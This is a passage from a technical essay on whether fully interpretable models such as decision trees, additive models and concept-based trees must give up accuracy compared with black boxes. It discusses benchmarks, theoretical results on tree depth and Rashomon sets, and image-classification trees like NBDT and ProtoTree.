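The figures from these three papers don't include an additive model or a small tree. If foundation models beat boosted trees on many small tables, and tuned boosted trees usually beat EBM, then the accuracy given up for full interpretability on such tables has probably grown since 2021. A benchmark by the industry analyst AIMultiple compares foundation models directly with one fully interpretable model, logistic regression. On tables with only numerical columns, logistic regression had an average ROC-AUC of 91.2%, against 93.7% for the best foundation model. On tables that also had categories, logistic regression's average fell to 77.5%.

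Tabular foundation models can also be made partially interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer of such a model with a weighted average of the labels in the training table. If three similar past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first defaulted, the predicted chance of default is 50%. The reader can look up those borrowers and check the sum. The paper also measures how many training rows effectively contribute, since an average over thousands of rows would be useless as an explanation. On 55 datasets, the resulting model, KernelICL, performed on par with existing foundation models. The layers that determine which borrowers count as similar are still a black box, so this result isn't evidence that a fully interpretable model would be as accurate.

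### Accuracy in the whole data-science process

Rudin and colleagues also claim that interpretability can improve accuracy when people can change the data as well as the model. Rudin's example is an effort to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded it, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. By the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful columns.

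This is one team's experience, and no second team used a black box and post-hoc tools on the same records for comparison. It makes the claim plausible but does not show how large the benefit usually is, or how much of it depends on full interpretability. Benchmarks cannot refute the claim either. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not let anyone construct better columns, and that better columns could change the ranking of the models.

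Panton and colleagues use artificial data to show how such an improvement could work. In one experiment, the answer was the sum of three separate processes, as a count of zoo injuries might combine bites, scratches and blows. Boosted trees with one test each had an average error of 2.94, and doubling their number did not help. Trees with three levels reduced the error to 2.02, but so did a formula with three parts, one for each process, and only 15 numbers to read. The improvement from deeper trees therefore does not by itself show that the columns interact in a way that needs a black box.

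Panton and colleagues designed these data to have a simple structure, so the experiment shows only that a poor choice of formula can cause a gap between readable and unreadable models. In another experiment, half of the relevant columns were missing. Deeper trees again did better, with an error of 7.04 against 7.41, because they could use the remaining columns to compensate. This time the team found no readable formula that did the same, and they recommended looking for the missing columns instead.

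## When must full interpretability cost accuracy?

Benchmarks compare only models that people have already trained, so a better algorithm might close the accuracy gaps they show. Full interpretability necessarily lowers accuracy only when no model small enough to read comes close to the best possible accuracy. Two small examples show how this can happen and how much it depends on the inputs the model receives.

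### Two rules that defeat small trees

Suppose each input is a list of ten independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct answer is "yes" if the number of ones is odd, a rule known as parity. After a decision tree has tested nine bits, one at a time, the tenth is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The number of ones is therefore equally likely to be odd or even, and either answer is right half the time. The same is true after fewer tests, so every tree with a depth below ten has an accuracy of exactly 50%. A tree that is always right needs a leaf for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs.

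Now suppose one coordinate of an embedding is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. A single split on that coordinate gives a perfect tree with two leaves.

With parity, a small tree gains no accuracy until it is complete. Other rules allow a gradual trade-off between tree size and accuracy. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if x₁ is greater than x₂. The boundary between the two answers is the diagonal of a square. An ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

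One such tree cuts the square into k vertical strips of equal width and splits each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. This gives 2k leaves. In each strip, the tree misclassifies two triangles whose short sides are 1/(2k) long, so its total error is

$$k \times 2 \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4k}.$$

Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 500 leaves. A single split on x₁ − x₂ makes no errors.

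In both examples a new coordinate shortens the rule, but something has to compute that coordinate. If x₁ is a household's income and x₂ is its spending, then x₁ − x₂ is its savings, and the model is still fully interpretable. If a neural network has learned to compute the parity coordinate, the two-leaf tree is only the head of a partially interpretable model. The hard part of the computation is now in the encoder, where people may not be able to follow it.

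The loss of accuracy also depends on the form of the model. A person can work out parity by counting the ones. A diagram like a decision tree, but with branches that can rejoin, needs only 19 tests for ten bits, because it just has to track whether the count so far is odd. The parity example therefore proves that small trees must lose accuracy, but not that every readable model must.

Some rules that suit decision trees are hard for neural networks to represent. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer, measuring their complexity by the size of their weights. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box-shaped region of inputs, and a network would need infinite complexity by this measure to reproduce that jump exactly. A network of finite complexity can still give the same yes-or-no decisions if the user compares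 its smooth score with a fixed cut-off.

### How deep must the tree be?

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied when a shallow decision tree can stand in for a given yes-or-no rule, such as a trained neural network. They fix a class of simple tests that the tree may use. They then consider every possible distribution of the inputs and allow a different tree for each. Exactly one of three things is true of any rule:

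- It is not approximable. For some distribution, no finite tree can get the error below a certain level.
- It is approximable but not interpretable. Trees can reach any accuracy, but no limit on their depth that depends only on the accuracy holds for every distribution.
- It is uniformly interpretable. Some fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

The main example is a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The rule is "yes" inside the disc and "no" outside. If the tests can use only vertical lines, the disc is not approximable, because no test can separate the centre from a point directly above it and outside the disc.

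If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disc arbitrarily closely by dividing the plane into enough cells. But if nearly all the data lie very close to the circle, on both sides, the tree needs many short edges to follow the curve. The closer the data lie to the circle, the more edges the tree needs, so the disc is approximable but not interpretable.

In the last version, the data leave an empty ring around the disc. A polygon whose boundary lies in the ring separates the two groups perfectly, wherever else the data lie, so this version is uniformly interpretable. For a disc of radius 1 and a ring 0.1 wide, a regular polygon with eight sides is enough, which gives a tree with eight tests. A ring 0.01 wide takes 23 sides.

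The theorem rules out anything in between, such as a depth that must grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks. This holds if the class of tests has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the tests can divide into two groups in every possible way. It is three for straight lines in the plane. If the VC dimension is infinite, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth of an interpretable rule's trees grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They leave open whether a fixed depth is enough.

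The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than guessing, say with an error of 40%, whatever the distribution. If they can, a majority vote among enough of these trees correctly classifies every point in a representative sample. Attaching the trees end to end turns the vote into one tree of fixed depth. If they can't, then for every depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth achieves this error, and a mixture of these distributions is a counterexample to any proposed limit on depth.

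The rule x₁ > x₂ fails this test when each split can use only one of the two numbers. If many pairs of points lie along the diagonal, with one point of each pair just above it and the other just below, a tree with few leaves can separate only a few pairs and misclassifies one point in each of the others. The rule is therefore approximable but not interpretable. But if x₁ and x₂ always differ by more than 0.01, a staircase of 50 strips makes no errors, and the rule is uniformly interpretable.

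A tree of fixed depth may still be far too large to read. Parity of ten bits is uniformly interpretable because a tree of depth ten computes it exactly for every distribution, but that tree has 1,024 leaves. The construction in the proof can produce much larger trees. For example, combining 100 trees of depth three by vote can require a single tree 300 levels deep. The theorem proves that a suitable tree exists, but doesn't show how to find it or how much data that would take.

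### When limited data favour the simpler model

Even if the best readable model is worse than the best black box, a team with limited data may not find the best black box. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse this by treating interpretability as a restriction on which models a learner may choose. They do not define interpretability, and assume only that someone has marked some models in a larger class as interpretable without looking at the training data. The learner picks the permitted model with the fewest training errors, ĥ. If R(h) is the true error rate of model h and H is the set of permitted models, then

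$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error is the error of the best permitted model, so restricting the set of models can never reduce it. The estimation error arises because the learner sees only a sample and may choose a model that fits that sample by luck. A smaller set contains fewer models that could fit by luck, so the restriction often reduces the estimation error. The following made-up figures show how the balance between the two errors can change with the amount of data.

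| Permitted models | Approximation error | Total error, 500 examples | Total error, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% + 8% = 18% | 10% + 0.8% = 10.8% |
| Interpretable only | 13% | 13% + 2% = 15% | 13% + 0.2% = 13.2% |

With 500 examples, the restriction raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, and with 50,000 it lowers accuracy by 2.4. In this example, the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, as in the standard worst-case bounds. With enough data, this error almost vanishes for both sets of models, so the restriction can no longer improve accuracy much. It then lowers accuracy by whatever it adds to the approximation error, which may be zero.

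The benefit on small datasets isn't guaranteed either. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a learned model can have a much smaller estimation error than the worst case for its class. The bounds are also tighter if the class contains a nearly perfect model, because the estimation error can then shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples. For example, a large class might have a capacity of 100 and contain a nearly perfect model, while an interpretable class has a capacity of 25 and does not. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is 1% for the large class and 5% for the interpretable one. Restricting the choice to the interpretable class would then be likely to increase both parts of the error.

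For decision trees, the calculation can be more specific. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, bound the error of the best-fitting tree with L leaves when the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error. With n examples and d columns, the error in excess of the unavoidable noise is, up to constant factors, at most

$$E_L + \frac{L \log(nd)}{n}.$$

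E_L is the approximation error of the best possible tree with L leaves, and it falls as L grows. The second term is the estimation error, which rises with L. If the best places to split were known in advance, the estimation error would be about L/n, and searching for them adds only the logarithmic factor.

For the diagonal rule, the strips have an error of 1/(2L). If we set the unknown constants to 1 for illustration, the sum is smallest at about 8 leaves for 1,000 examples and about 64 leaves for 100,000. With the smaller dataset, someone who cared only about accuracy would choose a tree small enough to read.

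### Costs that come from the search

A readable model can be as accurate as a black box and still be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "(smoker and over 60) or (diabetic and not treated) or (previous stroke)". If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form in time that grows polynomially with the number of columns, even when one fits the data perfectly.

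The problem becomes manageable if the learner is allowed to write the rule in a different form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w". With 20 yes-or-no columns, there are 40³ = 64,000 candidate conditions, counting each column and its opposite, and a simple algorithm can work through them. The result may be too long to read. Learning it also takes more data, because the number of examples needed grows with the cube of the number of columns instead of in proportion to it. Here, requiring the short form reduces the data needed but increases the computing time.

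Poor training can also make a readable model look worse than it is. Panton and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of ten coin flips in which the answer was the number of heads plus random noise. Unlike parity, this rule is a plain sum, so boosted trees with one test each can represent it exactly. With a learning rate of 0.05, which was too low for the number of trees, the one-test trees had an average error of 1.09, against 0.85 for trees with three levels. This gap could be mistaken for evidence that the flips interact. With the best learning rate for each, the one-test trees had the lower error, 0.788 against 0.816.

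Leo Breiman, who helped to invent the decision-tree algorithm CART, argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models, and graded trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the B grade applied to CART, which can miss an accurate small tree, not to decision trees in general. Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow, because a linear model forces risk to rise or fall steadily with age, while an additive model can let it fall and then level off.

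### When many models are equally good

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), full interpretability requires giving up accuracy when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. A large and varied set seems more likely to contain one. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr turned this idea into a mathematical argument.

They call the set of good models the Rashomon set, after the film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models F, it contains every model whose training loss is within θ of the lowest achievable:

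$$\{ f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \},$$

where f̂ is the best model in the class. If θ is 0.01 and the best model makes 20% errors, every model with at most 21% belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to it.

In the simplest version of the argument, the readable models are a random sample from a larger class. If the class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain about 5,200 models for the same chance. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is artificial, since nobody chooses readable models at random.

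A more realistic version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. It also assumes that the loss changes by at most K times the distance. The simple model nearest to the best complex one then has a loss at most Kδ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if Kδ is no more than θ. If the set is wide enough to contain several separate regions of size δ, it contains several simple models.

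The argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. This assumption fails completely for ten-bit parity, because every tree of depth less than ten is wrong on half of the inputs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also accepts that tiny Rashomon sets are easy to construct, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones.

Semenova and colleagues tested how often the conclusion holds in practice by running five algorithms on 38 public classification datasets: logistic regression and CART, which produced relatively simple models, and random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They could not count all the good models in such a large collection, so they estimated the Rashomon ratio from random decision trees with seven levels. They set θ to 5 percentage points.

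When the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed within about 5 points of each other. They also performed similarly on some datasets with a small ratio, so similar performance doesn't show that the ratio is large. Based on this pattern, the team suggests running several standard algorithms as a quick test and, if they score about the same, looking for a readable model that scores about as well.

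The evidence is weaker than the theorems might suggest. A gap of 5 points matters in many applications. The "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, so the argument from random samples guarantees nothing here. If simple models did well on these datasets, they did so because they lie closer to the good models than a random sample would. The team describes the results as evidence, not proof, that the assumptions roughly hold, and notes that most of the assumptions are hard to check on real data.

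A large set of good models may also contain no simple ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports on networks that differed only in random aspects of their training, such as the initial weights. On easy image datasets, including handwritten digits, almost every network belonged to the Rashomon set even for a small θ, so there were many good models, but all of them were neural networks.

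### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

Rashomon sets seem to be large for many tabular datasets about people, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers label noise as an explanation. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on events that no column records, such as whether the person finds a job, so two people with identical records can have different outcomes. The paper cites estimates of 8% to 38.5% label noise in real datasets.

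A short calculation shows the most direct effect. Suppose that noise flips each yes-or-no answer with probability ρ. A model whose error rate was e without noise now has an expected error rate of

$$e' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e.$$

The noise raises every model's error but shrinks the differences between models, multiplying them by 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.2, error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, so a gap of 5 points falls to 3. If θ is 3 points, the worse model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

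The paper's own argument has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. In the example, the better model's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 without noise and 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19 with it.
2. Higher variance makes training results less reliable. The main term in the paper's bound on the gap between training error and true error grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest variance among the good models. Doubling the variance has the same effect on this term as halving the number of examples.
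3. Analysts who notice the gap on validation data switch to simpler models. In tests on four datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell as the team added noise.
4. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, so an even simpler good model may be easy to find. Adding a level to a tree creates many more bad trees than good ones.

Semenova and colleagues prove the last step for full decision trees under two main conditions. Every leaf of a good tree must classify clearly more examples correctly than incorrectly, and some columns must be too uninformative to produce a good tree on their own. Calculations on 19 datasets showed the same pattern. But "good" here means close to the best model in the same class, so a high share of small trees can be good without matching a black box. The validation data in the third step provide that comparison.

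In another experiment, the team flipped up to 25% of the answers in 12 datasets and counted the good trees with at most four levels. On average, the number rose with the noise. Datasets that were noisy from the start, such as COMPAS, had more good trees than clean ones such as Monk 1. The team acknowledges that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like these. The link may also not hold for other ways of measuring loss. With a loss that gives large mistakes very heavy weight, a single outlier could determine which models count as good.

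Noise narrows the accuracy gap between simple and complex models without making the simple ones accurate. If it flips 20% of the answers in the parity example, the full tree's accuracy falls from 100% to 80% while every smaller tree stays at 50%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 30. The second and third steps also weaken as the dataset grows, because √(σ²/n) shrinks and analysts have less reason to simplify.

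### Which data meet the conditions?

The arguments that full interpretability sacrifices little accuracy apply best to tables with meaningful columns, unpredictable outcomes, a limited number of rows and a fairly smooth true pattern. Many datasets in medicine, lending and criminal justice fit this description. The theory suggests that fully interpretable models lose a little accuracy on these tables, as additive models do on TabArena. This is a weaker conclusion than Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer.

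Rudin contrasts these noisy problems with computer vision and language, where the right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, hardly varies for a given input. A complex model can then approach perfect accuracy, and there is little noise to hide a simpler model's errors. Rudin adds that complex neural networks have had no impact on many noisy problems, and that they can't. But tabular foundation models outperform other models on small tables, which is evidence against so strong a claim.

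Some image tasks have noisy labels. Radiologists, for example, can disagree about the grade of a knee X-ray. But even with noisy labels, small trees on raw pixels are unlikely to come close to the accuracy of the best models, because a single pixel carries almost no information about the label by itself. Images resemble parity in this way, and the remedy is similar. If an encoder first turns the image into a few informative coordinates, a short rule on those coordinates may be nearly as accurate as a complex head.

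## Can an interpretable decision rule be placed on a learned embedding?

Naming the coordinates of an embedding does not make the computation that follows readable, as Rudin and colleagues point out for medical networks. In the bird models, a typical head takes 112 concepts, passes them through 200 hidden units and outputs a score for each of 200 species. Schwartz and colleagues estimate that it has about 60,000 parameters, far too many for a person to work through.

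A linear head is simpler, but for the birds it would still have 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. It also cannot represent a rule in which one concept counts only when another is present, and this limitation can lead to leakage. A decision tree can represent such rules, and each prediction uses only a few of its tests. The most accurate trees on learned embeddings nearly match the networks they come from, but they test unnamed coordinates. Trees that test named concepts are easier to read, but on the birds one such tree had to pass over 40% of the photographs to a black box to match the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck.

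### Why not put the tree on the pixels?

A photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A decision tree with ten levels tests at most ten of these numbers, and moving the object a few pixels can change all ten. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, describe the accuracy of ordinary decision trees on image tasks as far from competitive. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, write that earlier attempts to turn networks into trees worked on small tabular datasets and handwritten digits but did poorly on standard photograph datasets.

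Wan and colleagues found that an ordinary decision tree trained on a network's embedding can be less accurate than the network itself. They used the embedding of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the tree classified 94.0% of images correctly and the network 95.0%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (64.5% against 75.9%), and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 (52.1% against 64.1%). A more flexible tree, whose tests could use weighted sums of coordinates, reached only 38.7% on CIFAR-100 and 15.6% on TinyImageNet, probably because it fitted the training images too closely. Wan and colleagues give no figure for a tree trained on raw pixels.

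### A tree made from the last layer's weights

Wan and colleagues' neural-backed decision tree avoids learning new tests. The last layer of an ordinary classifier holds one list of weights, $w_k$, for each class k, and the score of the class is the inner product $w_k \cdot z$, where z is the embedding. A clustering algorithm repeatedly joins the classes, or groups of classes, whose weights are most alike. This produces a binary tree with one class at each leaf. Each group j receives the average of its classes' weights, $n_j$, and at every branching point i the model computes

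$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,n_j \cdot z}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\,n_{j'} \cdot z}},$$

where the sum runs over the groups that the branching point separates.

The inner product with an average is the average of the inner products, so each test compares the average class scores of two groups. Suppose the scores are 4.0 for cat, 3.8 for dog, 6.0 for ship and 1.0 for truck. The animals average 3.9 and the vehicles 3.5, so the first test gives animals a probability of 60%. The test between cat and dog gives cat 55%.

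The hard version of the tree follows the more probable branch at each node and predicts "cat". The soft version multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the leaf with the highest result. Cat gets 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 and ship gets 0.40 × 0.99 ≈ 0.40, so it predicts "ship". Soft inference can recover from an uncertain early test, but the explanation then becomes harder to read, because the path to the answer may include a branch to which the model gave the lower probability.

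Wan and colleagues train the network with an extra loss on these path probabilities. Adding this loss raised the soft tree's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.9% to 77.1%. The table compares the trees with a larger network, WideResNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 97.6% | 82.1% | 67.7% |
| Soft tree | 97.6% | 83.0% | 67.7% |
| Hard tree | 97.6% | 82.2% | 64.4% |

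On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a decision tree built from a version of EfficientNet reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the network itself. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) reports 75.3% for an earlier tree.

The comparison makes the trees look slightly better than they should, since the extra loss also improves the original last layer. ResNet18's accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 64.1% to 66.6% after training with this loss, while the soft tree reached 64.2%. The tree was therefore 2.4 points less accurate than the improved network on TinyImageNet, though it lost no accuracy on CIFAR-100.

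The names given to the tests are less certain than the tree's accuracy. Wan and colleagues label each branching point afterwards using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A group containing cats and dogs is labelled with the most specific category that covers both. *SegNBDT* (2020), which extends the method to labelling the parts of an image, calls such rules only hypothesised, because nothing ties them to the input.

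Wan and colleagues checked the label "animal or vehicle" using kinds of animals and vehicles that were not in the network's training data. Between 80% and 95% of the images went to the expected side. But in another test, 88% of seashore photographs went to a vehicle branch, mostly to "ship", although they showed no vehicles. The choice between animal and vehicle apparently depends partly on blue backgrounds. In a less accurate network, the clustering put frogs, cats and airplanes in a group that has no sensible name.

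A survey roughly measured how much the paths help. People saw three images and had to find the one that was misclassified. When shown the tree's path without its last step, they succeeded in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 for saliency maps. Guessing would succeed about 200 times, so the path helped only slightly. About 37% of the tree's errors occurred at the omitted step.

### A tree of stored picture patches

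Nauta and colleagues' ProtoTree replaces abstract scores with pictures. It combines a decision tree with the prototypes of ProtoPNet, the network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. An encoder turns the photograph into a grid of 49 patches, and each test in the tree has one prototype p. The model finds the patch z closest to the prototype and sends the photograph to the right with probability

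$$p_{\text{right}} = \exp\big(-\min_z \lVert z - p \rVert\big).$$

A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 90%, and a distance of 2 gives 14%. During training, every photograph takes both branches at every test, weighted by these probabilities. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the prediction averages the leaves' probabilities, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf. This soft routing lets small changes to the encoder and the prototypes improve the prediction gradually, which gradient-based training requires.

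After training, the tree goes through three changes:

1. Leaves that give nearly the same probability to every species are useless, so the algorithm removes them. A bird tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes and keeps about 202.
2. As in ProtoPNet, each prototype becomes the nearest patch from a training photograph.
3. At each test, the tree now goes right if the probability exceeds 50%, which means a distance below 0.69, and left otherwise.

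The last change turns the soft tree into an ordinary one and reduces accuracy on the birds only from 82.20% to 82.07%. The drop is small because almost every remaining leaf stands for a single species. A photograph goes through 8.3 tests on average, whereas ProtoPNet compares each photograph with 2,000 prototypes. The tree also uses missing features as evidence. For example, it classifies one photograph as a scarlet tanager because the bird has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

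A single ProtoTree was still less accurate than opaque networks tested at the same image size. Those networks reached up to 87.5% on the birds and 93.8% on a dataset of 196 types of car, where the ProtoTree reached 86.6%. Averaging the predictions of five trees raised accuracy to 87.2% on the birds and 91.5% on the cars, but a reader may then have to check 45 prototypes for one bird image.

Nauta and colleagues do not report how accurate their encoder, ResNet50, is with an ordinary last layer, so one can't tell how much the tree itself reduces accuracy. Their encoder for birds was also pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. ProtoPNet reached 79.2% accuracy with a smaller encoder, so the ProtoTree's lead of 3 points may not be due to the tree.

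Nauta and colleagues call the result "fully simulatable". A person can follow the tests given the match scores, but a black box produces those scores. They admit that it is not always clear why the model scores a patch as similar to a prototype. Prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes hard to interpret, perhaps because one patch has to divide many species into two groups. Other prototypes showed background. One tree used a green leaf to distinguish a gray catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them. A reader can at least see this mistake and identify which test to distrust.

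### Newer trees that test named concepts

Both kinds of tree date from 2020, and more recent models use named concepts in their tests. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses a training objective similar to that of the neural-backed tree, but attaches named concepts to each branching point and learns the hierarchy along with the rest of the model. The concepts are spread over the hierarchy, so each decision involves only some of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 design in which every test received all the concepts and every leaf contributed to the answer, so no single path through the tree explains a prediction.

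*ConceptTree* (2026) applies concept trees to robots that handle objects, in tasks such as heating bread. It compares a tree of up to seven levels with a sparse linear model on the same concepts. The tree needed only a few concepts for each decision, and a few of them accounted for most of the path. The paper concludes that a tree is better for finding which step of a robot's decision went wrong.

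A tree can also make leakage visible. *Concept Flow Models* describes work by Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), who compared trees trained on hard concepts (only 0 or 1) with trees trained on soft ones. In the earlier example with two concepts and the answer "either is present", a tree trained on the soft values could solve the task by testing whether coordinate 1 exceeds 0.25. That threshold makes no sense for a concept that is either present or absent, so a reader who sees it can recognize the leak. A neural head could use the same threshold without anyone noticing.

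### Trees that defer hard cases

If a readable model is too inaccurate on some inputs, it can pass them to a black box. Frost and colleagues did this with short rule lists, and Schwartz and colleagues extended it to decision trees. Their tree, f, gives each input x one of three labels: 0, 1 or ⊥, which means "defer". The combined model, $f_{|b}$, keeps the tree's label if it is 0 or 1 and uses the prediction of a black box b if it is ⊥.

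Let R be the share of training inputs that the combined model gets wrong, and U the share that it defers. One can set a limit t on deferral and solve the constrained problem,

$$\min_f R(f_{|b}) \quad \text{such that } U(f) \le t,$$

or put a price λ on each deferral and solve the Lagrangian problem,

$$\min_f \big[ R(f_{|b}) + \lambda\, U(f) \big].$$

For a tree that already exists, the version with a penalty of λ per deferred input can be solved one leaf at a time. A leaf defers to the black box if that would avoid more than λ errors per input. The table shows made-up figures for a tree that divides 1,000 loan applicants among four leaves.

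| Leaf | Applicants | Errors by the tree | Errors by the black box | Errors avoided per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 6 | 0.005 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 15 | 0.15 |
| C | 200 | 70 | 10 | 0.30 |
| D | 100 | 45 | 40 | 0.05 |

Without deferral, the tree makes 183 errors. With a deferral penalty of 0.2, only leaf C defers to the black box, which reduces the errors to 123 and leaves 80% of applicants with a complete path. With a penalty of 0.1, leaf B defers too, and the errors fall to 78, but only half of applicants get a complete path. Leaf D has the highest error rate, but the black box's error rate there is almost as high, so deferring those applicants would prevent few errors.

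Limiting the share of cases deferred and charging a penalty per deferred case can lead to different choices. If the limit is 30%, the best choice is to defer C and D, which gives 118 errors. No penalty produces this choice, because any penalty low enough to make deferring D worthwhile also makes deferring B worthwhile. Finding the best set of leaves under a limit is a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of fixed size, and a computer can solve it exactly for a tree with few leaves. Schwartz and colleagues constructed data on which using a penalty instead of a limit lowered accuracy by almost 25 percentage points. On 13 real datasets, the average loss was below 0.3 points.

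### Does the tree need to know that it can defer?

Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of building these trees. CART-and-convert grows an ordinary tree with the greedy algorithm CART, then decides which leaves should defer. At every split, PI-CART favours separating regions where the black box is informative from regions where it isn't. PI-Branches searches for the tree with the lowest total of errors, deferral penalties and a penalty for each leaf. The search is exact if it finishes and tree depth isn't limited, but it needs binary features and a lot of memory.

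The team ran all three on 20 two-class datasets. PI-Branches ran out of memory on the two largest. The team also left three artificial datasets out of the averages because they resemble the parity problem, on which greedy splitting is known to fail. On one of them, PI-Branches scored 72.5% and CART-and-convert scored 51.6%.

On the remaining 15 datasets, the methods hardly differed. The score was the best accuracy available at each level of coverage (the share of inputs that the tree itself classifies), averaged over all levels. It was 85.4% for both PI-Branches and PI-CART, and 84.8% or 84.9% for CART-and-convert, depending on the splitting criterion. A few small datasets showed larger gaps, but these favoured different methods.

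A theorem explains part of this result. Suppose the black box is equally accurate everywhere, and let c be its error rate plus the price λ. Suppose also that CART has found the tree with the lowest possible error rate without deferral, R. Converting that tree costs at most the smaller of R and c, since one option is never to defer and another is always to defer. A cleverer tree can do better by deferring only in the worst regions. But a majority vote is wrong on at most half of any region, so when c is below one half, deferral cannot reduce the cost below 2cR. The difference is largest when c equals R, which gives

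$$R - 2R^2 = R(1 - 2R) \le \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

Growing the tree to account for deferral can therefore gain at most 12.5 points, or 8 points if R is 10%. This bound is far above the 0.6-point gap in the experiments, and it does not apply if the black box's accuracy varies a lot across the data. Schwartz and colleagues tested such a case with a black box that was always right on one half of the data and predicted at random on the other. In that case, PI-CART and PI-Branches clearly did better than CART-and-convert.

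Deferral still sacrifices some accuracy for interpretability, but it lets the user choose how much. On a dataset of spam e-mails, the black box was 94.7% accurate. The combined model's accuracy was 93.6% when the tree handled 31% of the messages, 90.9% when it handled 54%, and 83.0% when it handled 80%.

### Explaining 57% of the birds

Schwartz and colleagues also applied a deferring tree to the 112 bird concepts. A tree needs at least 200 leaves to distinguish 200 species, so they allowed eight levels, which gives up to 256 leaves. One image network predicted the concepts, and the team rounded its predictions to yes or no before passing them to the tree. When the tree deferred, a second network with 22.2 million parameters predicted the species directly from the pixels.

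In one pair of photographs, a green kingfisher and a belted kingfisher had the same results on the tree's first four tests. Both had a black bill and black upper parts, and neither had a black breast or an all-purpose bill. The fifth test, for a grey back, separated them. The tree correctly identified the green kingfisher, whose back was not grey, but deferred on the grey-backed belted kingfisher after two more tests.

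When the tree classified 57% of the photographs itself, the combined model was as accurate as the concept bottleneck with soft concepts and the 60,000-parameter head. For those photographs, the path through the tree is a sufficient explanation, since any photograph with the same answers along the path gets the same prediction. However, the path does not explain how the encoder detected the concepts.

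The other 43% become less interpretable than in an ordinary bottleneck. Their predictions come straight from the pixels, and correcting a concept affects the answer only if it leads the tree to a leaf that doesn't defer. The result doesn't show that a tree can replace the neural head, because the black box supplied part of the accuracy. The model better suits users who want complete reasons for as many cases as possible than users who want to correct concepts in every case.

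### Turning a network's policy into a tree

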